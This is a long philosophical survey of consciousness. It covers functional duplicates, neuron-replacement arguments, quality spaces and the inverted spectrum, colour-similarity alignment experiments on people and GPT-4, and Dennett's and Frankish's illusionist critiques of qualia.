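Papineau has shown how zombies could seem possible even if physicalism were true. They would also seem possible if dualism were true, so neither side can treat this appearance as decisive. The second premise remains in dispute. The pattern in other scientific identities gives Chalmers some support, because Papineau has to treat phenomenal concepts as an exception or find other concepts that behave like them.

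### A nation of neurons

Block's example is aimed specifically at functionalism. He imagines giving a billion people in China a two-way radio each, which connects them to one another and to an artificial body with no brain. They follow instructions shown on a display in the sky. Each person acts as a neuron and the radio links act as synapses, so together they duplicate the causal organisation of a human brain and control the body.

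1. If having experiences is a functional property, every functional duplicate of a conscious person has experiences.
2. The nation and the body could together form a functional duplicate of a conscious person.
3. It is possible for the nation and the body to have no experiences of their own, apart from those of the individual people.
4. Therefore, having experiences is not a functional property.

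A billion people are too few for each to stand in for one neuron, because Chalmers puts the number of neurons in a brain at about 10¹¹, or a hundred per person. But each person could do the work of a hundred neurons, so the shortage does not make the second premise false in principle. Integrated information theory probably implies, as Block says, that the nation as a whole is not conscious, because the people's brains would have a higher φs than the network of radio links.

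Functionalists generally reject the third premise. William Lycan suggests that people find it plausible because they are so much smaller than the system they are imagining. A creature the size of a neuron inside someone's head might be equally sure that nothing there could be conscious. His suggestion explains how the intuition could be wrong but gives no positive reason to think the nation has experiences.

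Sydney Shoemaker argues that a full functional duplicate of a person would have all the same beliefs, including the belief that it was in pain, and that a being with such beliefs must have some experiences. Opponents can reply that the duplicate's states would only resemble beliefs, or that it would have beliefs but be wrong about its pain. Tye's zombie twin is an example of the second possibility, since he has the same beliefs as Tye if beliefs are functional states.

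Even if Shoemaker is right, he has shown only that having some phenomenal character or other is functional. He accepted that two functional duplicates might have different colour experiences, such as inverted ones. A functionalist about pain or redness in particular would need a further argument.

Block's example is also a problem for physicalists who want to reject functionalism without accepting dualism. They have to say that molecule-for-molecule duplicates cannot differ in experience, even though such a difference is easy to imagine. Discussing inverted colours, Tye asks why they should trust imagination when it suggests that functional duplicates could differ, and he knows of no convincing answer. The same question applies to Block's nation, so anyone who denies that zombies are possible needs a better reason than the nation's strangeness to conclude that it could not be conscious.

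### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. He tries to do this without relying on intuitions about strange systems. By "fine-grained" he means detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and his usual example is the level of neurons. He imagines a silicon copy of himself, called Robot, and supposes that it has no experiences.

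1. If Robot has no experiences, a series of small replacements, each preserving functional organisation, leads from a conscious person to a system without experience.
2. Somewhere in this series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades.
3. Experience does not disappear suddenly, because replacing one neuron would not extinguish a whole field of vivid experience.
4. Experience does not fade, because a rational being in the middle of the series would then be completely wrong about its own experiences.
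5. Therefore, Robot has experiences.

The fourth premise is the most important. Chalmers imagines being at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache. Joe, a system halfway along the series, is at the same game. If experience fades, Joe sees only a pale pink and feels the mildest twinge, but he still praises the bright uniforms and complains about his head. He also believes what he says, at least if beliefs are functional states. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible because conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately when they are rational and not distracted.

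Chalmers extends the argument to Block's nation by imagining that tiny people replace the neurons one by one. Some could then take over others' tasks, keeping written records, until a single person did all the work. If the marks on paper kept the same causal organisation, he would expect the system to be conscious.

A second version of the argument concerns what an experience is like. Suppose Chalmers sees a red apple, and a silicon duplicate of him has the kind of experience he has when he sees blue. The series of systems between them must include two that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, since ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue. Engineers could install the silicon version of that tenth in his head as a backup, with a switch. Each time they flipped it, his experience of the apple's colour would change, but he would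 not notice, because his functional organisation would stay the same. Chalmers calls these changing experiences "dancing qualia". He originally considered this the stronger argument, but Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that he now prefers the one about fading.

### Objections to the replacement argument

John Searle imagined that as chips replaced someone's neurons, the person would notice they were going blind and want to cry out, but hear their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that this horror could not occur anywhere in the system, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before, and Searle would hardly say that the chips produce the person's new belief that they are going blind.

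Block objects that the argument begs the question. Joe's introspection misfires completely, which would ordinarily count as a malfunction. Chalmers says that Joe has no malfunction because he is functionally identical to a healthy person, but this assumes that only functional differences can matter to whether introspection works. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind but believe they can see, show that such large errors do occur. Chalmers answers that these patients are not fully rational. That is a reasonable description of the patients, but it does not answer Block, because nobody has observed whether rationality prevents such errors in someone whose neurons have been replaced. An opponent who already thinks that Robot's reports are mistaken has little reason to trust Joe's.

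The dancing qualia argument has the same difficulty. A person can notice a change only by processing information differently, which the set-up rules out. Someone who thinks experience depends partly on what the brain is made of would therefore expect the change to go unnoticed.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao have raised the possibility that only neurons and other living cells could match a brain's fine-grained organisation. Chalmers expects the obstacles to be merely technical. He adds that his principle would still hold even if they were not, because it is only the claim that *if* two systems have the same organisation, they have the same experiences. That is correct, but if no silicon system could duplicate a brain, we could not use the principle to determine whether any silicon system was conscious.

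Mogensen accepts Chalmers's assumption about introspection and argues that experience need neither fade nor vanish abruptly. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, the pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less clear whether the thing that has it is still a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which someone gradually replaces the metal with gold. At some point it becomes indefinite whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a bronze statue of anyone else. Likewise, it may be indefinite whether Joe has a vivid experience of the game, but he never definitely has a dim one. He is therefore never a conscious person who is wrong about what he experiences.

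This reply requires experience to have vague boundaries, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find counterintuitive. It also requires the parts of an experience to be conscious only because they belong to the whole. Otherwise, if surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first, Joe might lose his sight, keep his hearing and fail to notice. Chalmers cannot easily reject this second requirement, because he and Bayne suggested that the whole of an experience is more basic than its parts. Someone else could reject it by appealing to theories such as Lamme's, on which local activity in the visual areas is enough for visual experience. But those theories suggest that people can have experiences they cannot report, which casts doubt on Chalmers's assumption about introspection.

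### Meaning, knowledge and existence

People easily conceive of zombies, and this is evidence about what "having experiences" means. If someone can understand a complete functional description of a person and still sensibly ask whether that person has experiences, the phrase does not mean the same as the description. This is a problem for functionalists who present their view as an analysis of ordinary words, but not for those who expect scientists to discover which function experience is, as they discovered what water is.

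Mary's case gives good reason to think that people do not normally learn what an experience is like from a description. Jackson later added that they could know this without having had the experience, because a false memory of it would be enough. A functionalist can accept both points, since being in a functional state is different from knowing a description of it. To conclude that experience involves non-physical facts, one also has to show that Mary gains more than an ability or a new concept.

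Claims about what exists require stronger premises, and the zombie argument depends on inferring that zombies are possible from the fact that people can conceive of them. The replacement argument does not need that inference, but even if it succeeds, it shows only that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers calls this conclusion "nonreductive functionalism". He believes both that zombies are possible and that a silicon duplicate of a person would be conscious. These beliefs are consistent because a law of nature could connect experience with functional organisation even if experience were a further property of the world.

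## Whether qualities can be defined by their similarities

If Chalmers's replacement argument succeeds, a silicon duplicate of someone who sees red also sees red. But the argument does not explain what makes the experience one of red rather than green. Structuralists about qualia offer an explanation based on how colours compare. Red looks more like orange than like green or blue, and purple looks like a mixture of red and blue. They hold that red is nothing more than its position in this web of similarities and differences.

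The philosopher Austen Clark treats sensory qualities as relational in this way in *A Theory of Sentience*. The higher-order theorist David Rosenthal identifies them by their role in perception, which depends on which stimuli a creature can tell apart. Johannes Kleiner's *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* finds similar ideas in almost every field that studies consciousness. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) discusses the weaker hypothesis that such relations are part, but perhaps not all, of what an experience is like.

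Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, distinguishes the claim that people can know only the structure of phenomenal character from the claim that phenomenal character has nothing but structure. London's distances from other cities may identify it uniquely, but London is not a set of distances. A structuralist who says that red is nothing more than a position in a structure of similarities needs the second claim.

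If redness is defined by its similarities to other qualities, it is not intrinsic, which removes one reason to doubt that it is functional. But similarity between experiences is functional only if it consists in causal roles. Rosenthal's view is that it does, roughly because two qualities are similar to the extent that a creature has trouble telling the corresponding stimuli apart. One could instead regard felt similarity as a basic fact about experience that no causal role captures.

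### Building a quality space

A quality space is a map on which qualities lie closer together the more alike they seem. Alex Byrne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, gives the example of patches of crimson (a deep red), vermilion (an orange-red) and turquoise. Suppose someone rates how different each pair looks, from 0 (no difference) to 7 (the greatest difference).

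| | Crimson | Vermilion | Turquoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Vermilion | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Turquoise | 6 | 7 | 0 |

Treating the ratings as distances gives a triangle with sides of 2, 6 and 7. The three colours do not fit on a line, because 2 and 6 do not add up to 7, so the map needs at least two dimensions. Maps of all the colours usually have three dimensions: hue, lightness and saturation (how vivid a colour is).

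Crimson is the only patch at distances of 2 and 6 from the others, so one can define it without using any colour names:

x is crimson ⇔ ∃y ∃z [ d(x, y) = 2 and d(x, z) = 6 and d(y, z) = 7 ]

Here d(x, y) is how different x and y look. The definition resembles the one for a state of Block's counting machine, because it describes each item only by its relations to the others. In a space with more colours, other sets of three might have the same distances, so a full definition would have to describe the whole space. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) quotes the philosopher Holger Lyre, who accepts that each experience depends on all the others. Oddly, this would mean that Fred, the man in Jackson's story who sees an extra colour, sees a blue at least slightly different from everyone else's, even if he compares it with yellow and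 green exactly as they do.

A map made of points may also be too simple. Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, argues that it cannot represent how precise an experience is. Someone may see an object as crimson when looking straight at it, but only as red from the corner of their eye. Lee represents qualities as regions, with larger regions for less precise experiences. The distance from x to y on a map must also equal the distance from y to x, whereas people's similarity ratings can depend on which colour they see first. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* cites repeated findings of this kind for colours, faces and objects. These problems call for better mathematics, but they do not show that qualities are more than relations.

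### The inverted spectrum

In 1689 the philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet might produce the same idea in one person's mind that a marigold produces in another's. Both people would call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and they would sort flowers equally well. Locke thought nobody could discover the difference, because one person's mind cannot pass into another's body. *How to think about mental qualities* explains that such an inversion seems completely undetectable because other people cannot observe it and each person has first-hand access only to their own experience.

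If two people could have the same pattern of similarities and the same functional organisation, but different experiences of violets, then neither an experience's position in that pattern nor its causal role could be what makes it an experience of blue. The argument requires only that someone could have inverted colours.

Byrne describes a more exact version, using a circle of hues with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. When a woman called Invert looks at any hue, she has the experience that other people have when they look at the opposite hue. The choice of opposites matters because rotating the circle by only 45 degrees would give her an experience of orange when she looked at pure red. Her descriptions would then reveal the change, since orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, whereas pure red does not look like a mixture.

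Other people could detect even the half-turn, because colour space is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. Invert has the experience of yellow when she looks at things she calls "blue", so she would judge vivid "blue" things to be lighter than vivid "yellow" ones, and other people would disagree. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. Several bluish reds would therefore look to Invert like the same yellowish green, so she couldn't tell apart samples that others can.

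The vision scientist Stephen Palmer identified three swaps that avoid the problem with light yellows. One exchanges red with green, another exchanges blue with yellow and black with white, and the third does both. But each swap still seems detectable in some way. For example, dark yellow looks brown, which seems a different colour from yellow, while dark blue still looks blue. Such differences need to be based on what people can see rather than on one particular colour chart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* warns against assuming that exactly one of the many colour spaces is the real one.

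Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block reply that human colour vision is irrelevant. Shoemaker suggests the case of someone who sees only black, white and grey, for whom light and dark might be exchanged. Block suggests creatures whose colour experience lacks the human irregularities. A small change to the table illustrates their point. If vermilion differed from turquoise by 6 instead of 7, crimson and vermilion would each be at distances of 2 and 6 from the other colours. Exchanging them would leave every rating the same, so a definition by position would fit both, although they look different.

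David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible quality space must be asymmetrical, which would rule out any creature whose qualities could be swapped unnoticed. *Inverting qualia with group theory* shows how strict the symmetry would have to be. In its toy example, images have three colour channels, and swapping two of them goes unnoticed only if none of the viewer's mental operations distinguishes between the channels. A creature that found one colour alarming and another restful would not meet this condition, but a simpler mind might.

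If a perfectly symmetrical colour space is possible, a structuralist could compare its colours to the two square roots of −1, i and −i. Exchanging them throughout mathematics leaves every equation true, and it makes no sense to wonder whether one mathematician's i is another's −i. Similarly, there might be no fact about whether one creature's crimson is another's vermilion, even though each creature can tell the two apart. The logical positivists dismissed the inverted spectrum for a different reason. They held that a claim nobody can verify is meaningless.

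The comparison with numbers is consistent, but accepting it means giving up an ordinary belief. Someone who sees crimson seems to be aware of a definite quality, which another creature's experience seems either to have or to lack. If this impression is correct, describing a colour by its position in a symmetrical space leaves something out. The human colour space is lopsided, so a swap of colours would be detectable, but this does not show that human colours are nothing but positions.

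### Matching people's colours without names

Experiments can test whether different people's colour spaces have the same structure, usually by checking whether two people give similar ratings to the same pairs of samples. But this assumes that one person's experience of a red sample corresponds to another person's experience of it, which the inverted spectrum calls into question. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used a method that does not make this assumption.

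Imagine a second table like the one above, with the colour names replaced by A, B and C. The distance from A to B is 6, from A to C is 2, and from B to C is 7. Only one assignment fits both tables: A is crimson, B is turquoise and C is vermilion. For larger tables, a computer searches for the matching with the smallest total mismatch:

min over Γ of Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

D_ij is the distance between colours i and j in one space, and D′_kl is the distance between k and l in the other. Γ_ik is the weight the matching gives to pairing i with k. The sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l, and it is small when the matching takes each pair of colours in one space to a pair about as far apart in the other. The researchers use which colour each sample is only afterwards, to check whether red was matched with red.

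Kawakita and colleagues collected ratings of 93 colours online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of whom probably had a red-green deficiency. There were 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour with itself, and no participant rated more than 162, so the researchers combined the ratings of 128 people into one colour space and compared it with the space of another 128. They repeated each type of comparison 20 times with different random groups. The table gives the average percentage of colours whose correct match ranked first, in the top three or in the top five.

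| Groups | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical and atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The matches within each group are good evidence that colour space is asymmetrical. If it were perfectly symmetrical, a rotated matching would have fitted the ratings as well as the correct one, and the method could not have distinguished the two.

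The failure to match colours between the two groups is harder to interpret. In one example, the groups' distances had a correlation of 0.66, so their colour spaces were broadly similar, yet the matching was no better than chance. Kawakita and colleagues attribute this to a local difference in the spaces, where reds and greens lie close together for people with atypical vision. Such a difference can evidently disrupt the matching of the whole space, so the low score does not show that nearly every colour looks different to the two groups. A structuralist who defines each colour by the whole space may still believe that nearly every colour does, but the experiment does not establish it.

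The study also does not show that any two individuals share a colour space, because averages can conceal individual differences. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would require more than 4,000 ratings from each. Even a perfect match would satisfy only what the researchers call a necessary condition for two people to have the same experiences. Someone who believes in undetectable inversion expects inverted people to give the same ratings as everyone else.

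Similarity ratings may not measure experience in particular. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, raise this objection to a study of children and adults by Moriguchi and colleagues. Models of basic colour signals, starting with those from the cone cells in the eye, already account well for such ratings. Differences at any stage of visual processing could change the ratings, so they cannot isolate whatever is specific to qualia. A structuralist can reply that experience may inherit its structure from the eye. But if unconscious stages of vision have the same structure, that structure is not enough to make a state conscious.

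Brain recordings give some independent reason to doubt that hidden inversions are common. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows. They could predict which colour a person was seeing from patterns in other people's brains. If experience depends on the brain, inverted people's brains should differ somewhere from other people's, although the difference could be too fine for a scanner to detect. Bartels says that the findings cannot show how it feels to see red.

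### Systems that match without seeing

In a study first released in 2023, the same group applied the method to OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* found that GPT-4's similarity ratings could be matched with those of people with typical colour vision, but only 1.08% of its colours matched those of people with atypical vision. The model had presumably learned the pattern from human writing. Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024) suggest that language may have emerged partly as people aligned their inner representations with one another, which would help explain why text carries so much of this structure.

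Later comparisons with other models have had mixed results. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) found that some image-processing models treat colours as similar along directions that partly match those along which people find colours hard to tell apart. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), people and models chose colours for words. Both chose red for "fire", but the models chose blue for "apple".

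Structuralists disagree about what a close match between GPT-4's pattern of colour similarities and the human one shows. If the right pattern is enough for having the quality, GPT-4 had an experience of red, unless its pattern differed from the human one in a way that matters. Kawakita and colleagues reject this inference because they regard matching structure as necessary but not sufficient. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen makes the same point about language models to dispute the claim that the human experiments show people share their colour experiences.

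Other structuralists can say that a position determines which quality an experience has, provided that the system has experiences at all. On this view, structuralism explains how red differs from green, but not why there is anything it is like to see either. Rosenthal can also exclude GPT-4 because it compared codes for colours and did not tell coloured surfaces apart. He could allow that an image-processing model has mental qualities, because on his higher-order theory they need not be conscious.

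### The objection from structure alone

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that physics reveals only the structure of the world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure whatever. Take a penny, a dime and a quarter, and assign the number 2 to the penny and the dime, 6 to the penny and the quarter, and 7 to the dime and the quarter. The coins now have the structure of the colour table. The earlier definition of crimson avoids this result only because d means how different two colours look. A definition that mentioned nothing but structure would have to replace d with "some relation or other":

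x is crimson ⇔ ∃d ∃y ∃z [ d(x, y) = 2 and d(x, z) = 6 and d(y, z) = 7 ]

The penny satisfies this definition, and so does any member of any group of three things. The definition therefore says nothing about colour.

Kleiner argues that the objection threatens any theory that assigns structures to experiences and is meant to cover creatures that do not share human language. People can point to examples to show one another which relation they mean, but theorists cannot do this for a bat's experiences. Integrated information theory provides a way to calculate a structure for any system, but not to translate that structure into a description of experience. Chalmers calls this gap the theory's "Rosetta Stone problem".

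Several replies restrict which relations count. Lyre follows Russell in holding that people are directly acquainted with certain relations in space and time, which the sense organs preserve. Chalmers follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in requiring the relations to be natural, unlike an arbitrary assignment of numbers to coins. William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup instead conclude from the objection that experiences must have intrinsic qualities as well as relations.

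Kleiner's own solution is based on how experiences change. Suppose a theory attributes the relation "lighter than" to someone's colour experiences. Kleiner requires the experiences themselves to have a corresponding feature, such as one colour looking lighter than another. This feature must remain whenever a change of colours preserves the relation, and disappear whenever a change does not. The coins have no such feature, because the numbers exist only on paper.

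The solution works best for structures with symmetries, as Kleiner acknowledges. If no rearrangement of a structure's elements preserves it, adding relations does not change that, so the test cannot distinguish the richer structure from the simpler one. This is awkward for structuralists, who need asymmetry to rule out the inverted spectrum. They could apply the test to one relation at a time, since exchanging two equally light colours preserves "lighter than" even if it changes other similarities. They would then have to show that these relations together capture everything about how the colours look.

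Rosenthal's approach suggests a simpler restriction, counting only relations that consist in a creature's ability to tell things apart. This excludes the coins, which have no such abilities, and makes qualities functional properties. A structuralist who instead takes d to be felt similarity also excludes the coins, but defines the qualities of experience in terms of experience and still has to explain what makes a similarity felt.

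## Whether the words refer to nothing

Structuralists, representationalists and dualists disagree about what the redness of an experience is, but they agree that some experiences have it. Other philosophers think that people merely judge that their experiences have such qualities, and that a theory only has to explain these judgements. Daniel Dennett defended such a view about qualia in 1988, and Keith Frankish later defended one about phenomenal consciousness as a whole.

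### The properties Dennett rejects

*Quining Qualia* attacks properties that have four features, which Dennett finds in the philosophical tradition.

- They are ineffable: nobody can tell another person exactly how something tastes to them.
- They are intrinsic, which seems to imply that they are simple and have no parts to analyse.
- They are private: no outside test can reveal them, so nobody can compare one person's with another's.
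- They are directly apprehensible: the person who has them is immediately acquainted with them.

Dennett imagines a machine that analyses a sample of wine and types out a verdict such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot". It might beat human tasters on every test of accuracy. Some people are sure that, whatever functional properties its inner states had, it would still lack what they have when they taste wine. They believe in the qualia that Dennett rejects.

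He accepts that people have conscious experiences and that experiences have properties. When someone experiences a thing as one way rather than another, some property of what is happening inside them makes this so. But he claims that no property of experience is special in any of the four ways.

### The two coffee tasters

In Dennett's best-known example, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn are tasters at Maxwell House whose job is to keep the coffee's flavour constant. After about six years, neither likes it any more. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same to him as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says that his standards are the same, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the processing behind them, so the coffee no longer tastes to him as it did.

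Either man could be wrong. Chase's standards might have stayed the same while the taste changed for him too slowly to notice, which is the condition Sanborn describes. Sanborn might be misremembering how the coffee used to taste, like someone who returns to a childhood classroom and finds the desks smaller than they remember. Each man might also have undergone a mixture of the two changes. Each can be confident only that he used to like the coffee and now does not, which could result from a new taste judged by the old standards or the old taste judged by new standards.

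Other people could test the two stories. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee that he tasted a few minutes earlier, nobody should trust his memory of how one tasted six years ago. A fault close to Sanborn's taste buds would support Sanborn's account. But Dennett argues that even complete knowledge of the nervous system would leave some cases open. Suppose surgeons cross Chase's taste nerves so that sugar tastes salty, and he adapts until he passes every test as he did before. Researchers find that he adapted through a change in how his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. There are still two possibilities:

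1. Sugar still produces the wrong quale, but Chase's memories have changed to match it, so he notices nothing odd.
2. The comparison with memory takes place before the quale arises, so sugar produces the original quale again.

The researchers could know every step between Chase's tongue and his report without knowing at which step the quale occurs. Chase could not tell them, because everything would seem normal to him in both cases.

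Dennett concludes that qualia cannot be both directly apprehended and intrinsic. If the taste is separate from Chase's reaction to it, he needs other people's tests to find out whether it has changed, so he does not apprehend it directly. If the reaction is part of the taste, then the taste depends on his attitudes and is not intrinsic. Chase's wife takes the second view when she tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience.

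A defender of qualia can reply that Chase at least knows how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett answers that claiming this knowledge is pointless if it has no bearing on whether Chase or Sanborn is right. That is too demanding, because knowing how something tastes now could be real knowledge even if it revealed nothing about the past. The example refutes the view that introspection can detect every change in qualia, but it does not rule out intrinsic qualities that people remember badly. Believers in such qualities do have to admit that introspection is a poor guide to them.

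### Why tastes seem impossible to describe

Dennett also explains why experiences might seem ineffable even if they have no ineffable properties. Spies in the Julius and Ethel Rosenberg espionage case tore a Jell-O box in two so that the people holding the halves could identify each other. The torn edge was so complex that the only practical way to describe its shape was to say that it fit the other half. On his account, people's senses likewise respond to complex properties that people can identify only as whatever their senses are responding to.

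Training can make such a property easier to describe. Someone who plucks the lowest string of a guitar may hear an indivisible sound. If they then touch the string lightly over the octave fret and pluck it again, they hear a higher, purer note. When they next pluck the open string, they can pick out that note within the original sound, and so describe the sound in a way they could not before.

Tye distinguishes four senses of "qualia". Dennett's attack applies most directly to the strictest, in which qualia must be, among other things, indescribable and impossible to be wrong about. It also counts against qualia in the narrow sense, which are intrinsic, if reactions are part of what an experience is like. It does not refute qualia in the broad sense, because coffee can taste some way to Chase even if the taste consists partly of his reactions.

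Dennett would still give up the word "qualia". Sydney Shoemaker proposed a milder definition, on which qualia are the "qualitative or phenomenal" features that make experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett replies that "phenomenal" has no obvious meaning here. Some of his visual states tend to make him think about going to bed, and he can notice this by introspection, but it is unclear whether that tendency counts as a phenomenal feature. He suspects that any explanation of "phenomenal" would lead back to properties that are ineffable, private and directly apprehensible.

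### Qualia without the special features

Most physicalists agree with Dennett that experiences have no ineffable or private properties, but they think that experiences still have a subjective feel. Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, calls the traditional properties "classic qualia" and the physicalists' thinner version "diet qualia". He argues that the thinner notion has no content of its own. To show this, he introduces "zero qualia", which are whatever properties of an experience lead a person to judge that it has classic qualia. His argument runs roughly as follows:

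1. Diet qualia must be something more than zero qualia, because an experience could lead someone to make these judgements without having any feel.
2. If the extra element is a feel that really is intrinsic, ineffable and private, diet qualia are classic qualia.
3. If the extra element only seems to have those features, and this seeming is just a tendency to judge that it has them, diet qualia are zero qualia.
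4. There is no other account of what the extra element could be.

The last step is a challenge to physicalists rather than something Frankish can prove, since people often understand a word that they cannot define.

Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines phenomenal consciousness through examples. His positive examples include the colours people see when they press on their closed eyes, a tune they imagine, sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, and a person's readiness to answer "twenty-four" before anyone has asked them what six times four is. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the feature most obvious to common sense that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. One might teach someone the word "pink" in the same way, without first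 settling what colours are.

This definition requires the examples to have something important in common, but it does not require experiences to be intrinsic, ineffable or private. Schwitzgebel's best guess is that none of these is true of every experience. He also requires the concept to leave people room to wonder how experience is related to any particular function, which he calls the "wonderfulness condition". For example, he wonders whether snails have experiences, although they presumably make no judgements about any they have. The concept of phenomenal consciousness therefore differs from that of zero qualia.

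Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, accepts the definition but denies that it meets his challenge, because it is compatible with his own view. The feature that the positive examples share could be whatever makes people judge that they have qualia. Schwitzgebel's statement that he did not mean any feature of that sort does not exclude this proposal. Similarly, people who point to lakes and rivers to explain "water" refer to H2O even if they have no chemical description in mind. The snail shows that there are two concepts, but both could apply to one property.

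If Schwitzgebel's definition by example gives the meaning of "phenomenal consciousness", the words refer to something even if Frankish is right about its nature. They would fail to refer only if the examples had nothing important in common. Frankish's claim that phenomenal consciousness does not exist depends on giving the words a richer meaning.

Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts that "phenomenal", "qualia" and "what-it's-like-ness" have a clear meaning, because philosophers define them in terms of one another. He thinks the resulting questions are too unclear to pursue. He also observes that few people outside philosophy find their experiences inexplicable when they introspect, so it is odd to say that everyone is under an illusion. Frankish replies that people acquire the richer concept of experience through a mixture of introspection and reflection, for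 instance by asking where the colour of an after-image is. He compares this with puzzles about probability, which mislead only people who already have some grasp of the subject. His answer explains how philosophers could be under an illusion, but it makes the illusion depend partly on what people have learned.

### What illusionists deny and what they keep

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) gives the standard statement of illusionism, the view that no experience has phenomenal properties, physical or non-physical. On this view, experiences seem to have them because introspection gives people a partial and distorted picture of their own sensory states.

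Frankish calls the properties that introspection distorts "quasi-phenomenal". Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is the physical property that typically causes people to represent their experience as having a reddish feel. It may be a complicated mixture of features, and it is not itself a feel. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares the situation to viewing an object built by Richard Gregory, which looks like an impossible solid triangle from one particular angle and like an ungainly construction from most others. Introspection would be like looking from that particular angle.

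Illusionists accept that people see, feel pain and feel sad, that these states powerfully affect thought and action, and that people can recognise them by introspection. A summary on the website Closer to Truth, which Frankish checked in September 2025, describes consciousness as real but not what it seems. Illusionists can even accept that there is something it is like to have an experience, if this means only that the person represents the experience to themselves. In that sense, there would also be something it is like to be a zombie, since a zombie's introspection works exactly as its twin's does.

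This view is "strong" illusionism. According to "weak" illusionism, experiences do have phenomenal properties, but introspection misrepresents them as ineffable, intrinsic or private. Many physicalists are weak illusionists in this sense. Frankish thinks their position is unstable because they have to explain what makes a property phenomenal if it has none of these features. He compares them to someone who says that psychokinesis is real, but means only that some people can create the illusion of moving objects with their minds.

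The comparison is fair only if nothing can be phenomenal without the special features, just as nobody can move objects with their mind without actually moving them. Scientists kept calling objects coloured after they learned that colours partly depend on observers. Frankish admits that people could similarly use "phenomenal properties" for quasi-phenomenal ones, though he expects this to cause confusion. Strong and weak illusionism therefore differ largely over how broadly the word "phenomenal" can be used.

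Frankish suggests that everyday talk about how experiences feel is like talk about fiction. A theatregoer who calls King Lear's anguish heart-breaking is responding to a fictional agony, not describing the actor's gestures or the actor, who feels no anguish. But the comparison is misleading for real pain. Lear's pain upsets people on stage only in the story, whereas illusionists agree that a person with toothache is really in a state that distresses them.

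### Whether an illusion of experience is an experience

The most common objection to illusionism is that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. The philosopher John Searle argued that, for consciousness, appearance and reality are the same. A stick in water can look bent when it is straight, but on this view someone who seems to himself to be in pain really is in pain.

According to Frankish, this objection confuses two meanings of "seem". If seeming to have a greenish experience means having an inner state with a greenish feel, nobody can seem to have such an experience without having one. Illusionists instead mean that a person's introspection represents them as having a greenish experience. A representation need not have the property it represents. For example, the word "green" can be printed in black ink.

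François Kammerer, whose account Frankish summarises, explains why the objection seems so convincing. He proposes that people have an innate theory of how perception works, and that it makes an illusion of experience look contradictory:

1. To have an illusion of something is to be affected in the same way as when one correctly perceives it, although it is absent.
2. Anyone who correctly perceives an experience of their own is having that experience.
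3. So anyone affected in that same way is having the experience.
4. An illusion of the experience would therefore require it to be both present and absent.

Kammerer thinks this reasoning uses an everyday concept of illusion that illusionists can replace. In their sense, an illusion need only be a false representation that introspection systematically produces and that persists even when people know it is false. His explanation shows how illusionism could seem absurd and still be true, but it gives no independent reason to think it is true.

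Realists can answer that people do not learn about their experiences through representations. Chalmers holds that anyone who has a phenomenal property is directly acquainted with it, and so cannot be wrong about it. Frankish objects that a person has to represent a phenomenal property in order to remember it, think about it or report it, and representations can be wrong. Acquaintance would then make no difference to anything the person thinks or says.

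Dennett also uses the example of change blindness. People often fail to notice that part of a picture keeps changing colour if something briefly interrupts their view between the two versions. If the phenomenal character of their experience changes each time, they can be unaware of changes in their own experience. If it changes only once they notice, it appears to depend on their judgements. A realist can accept the first description, as Block does when he says that a person heard a drill before noticing it. This keeps experience independent of judgement but limits what acquaintance can guarantee.

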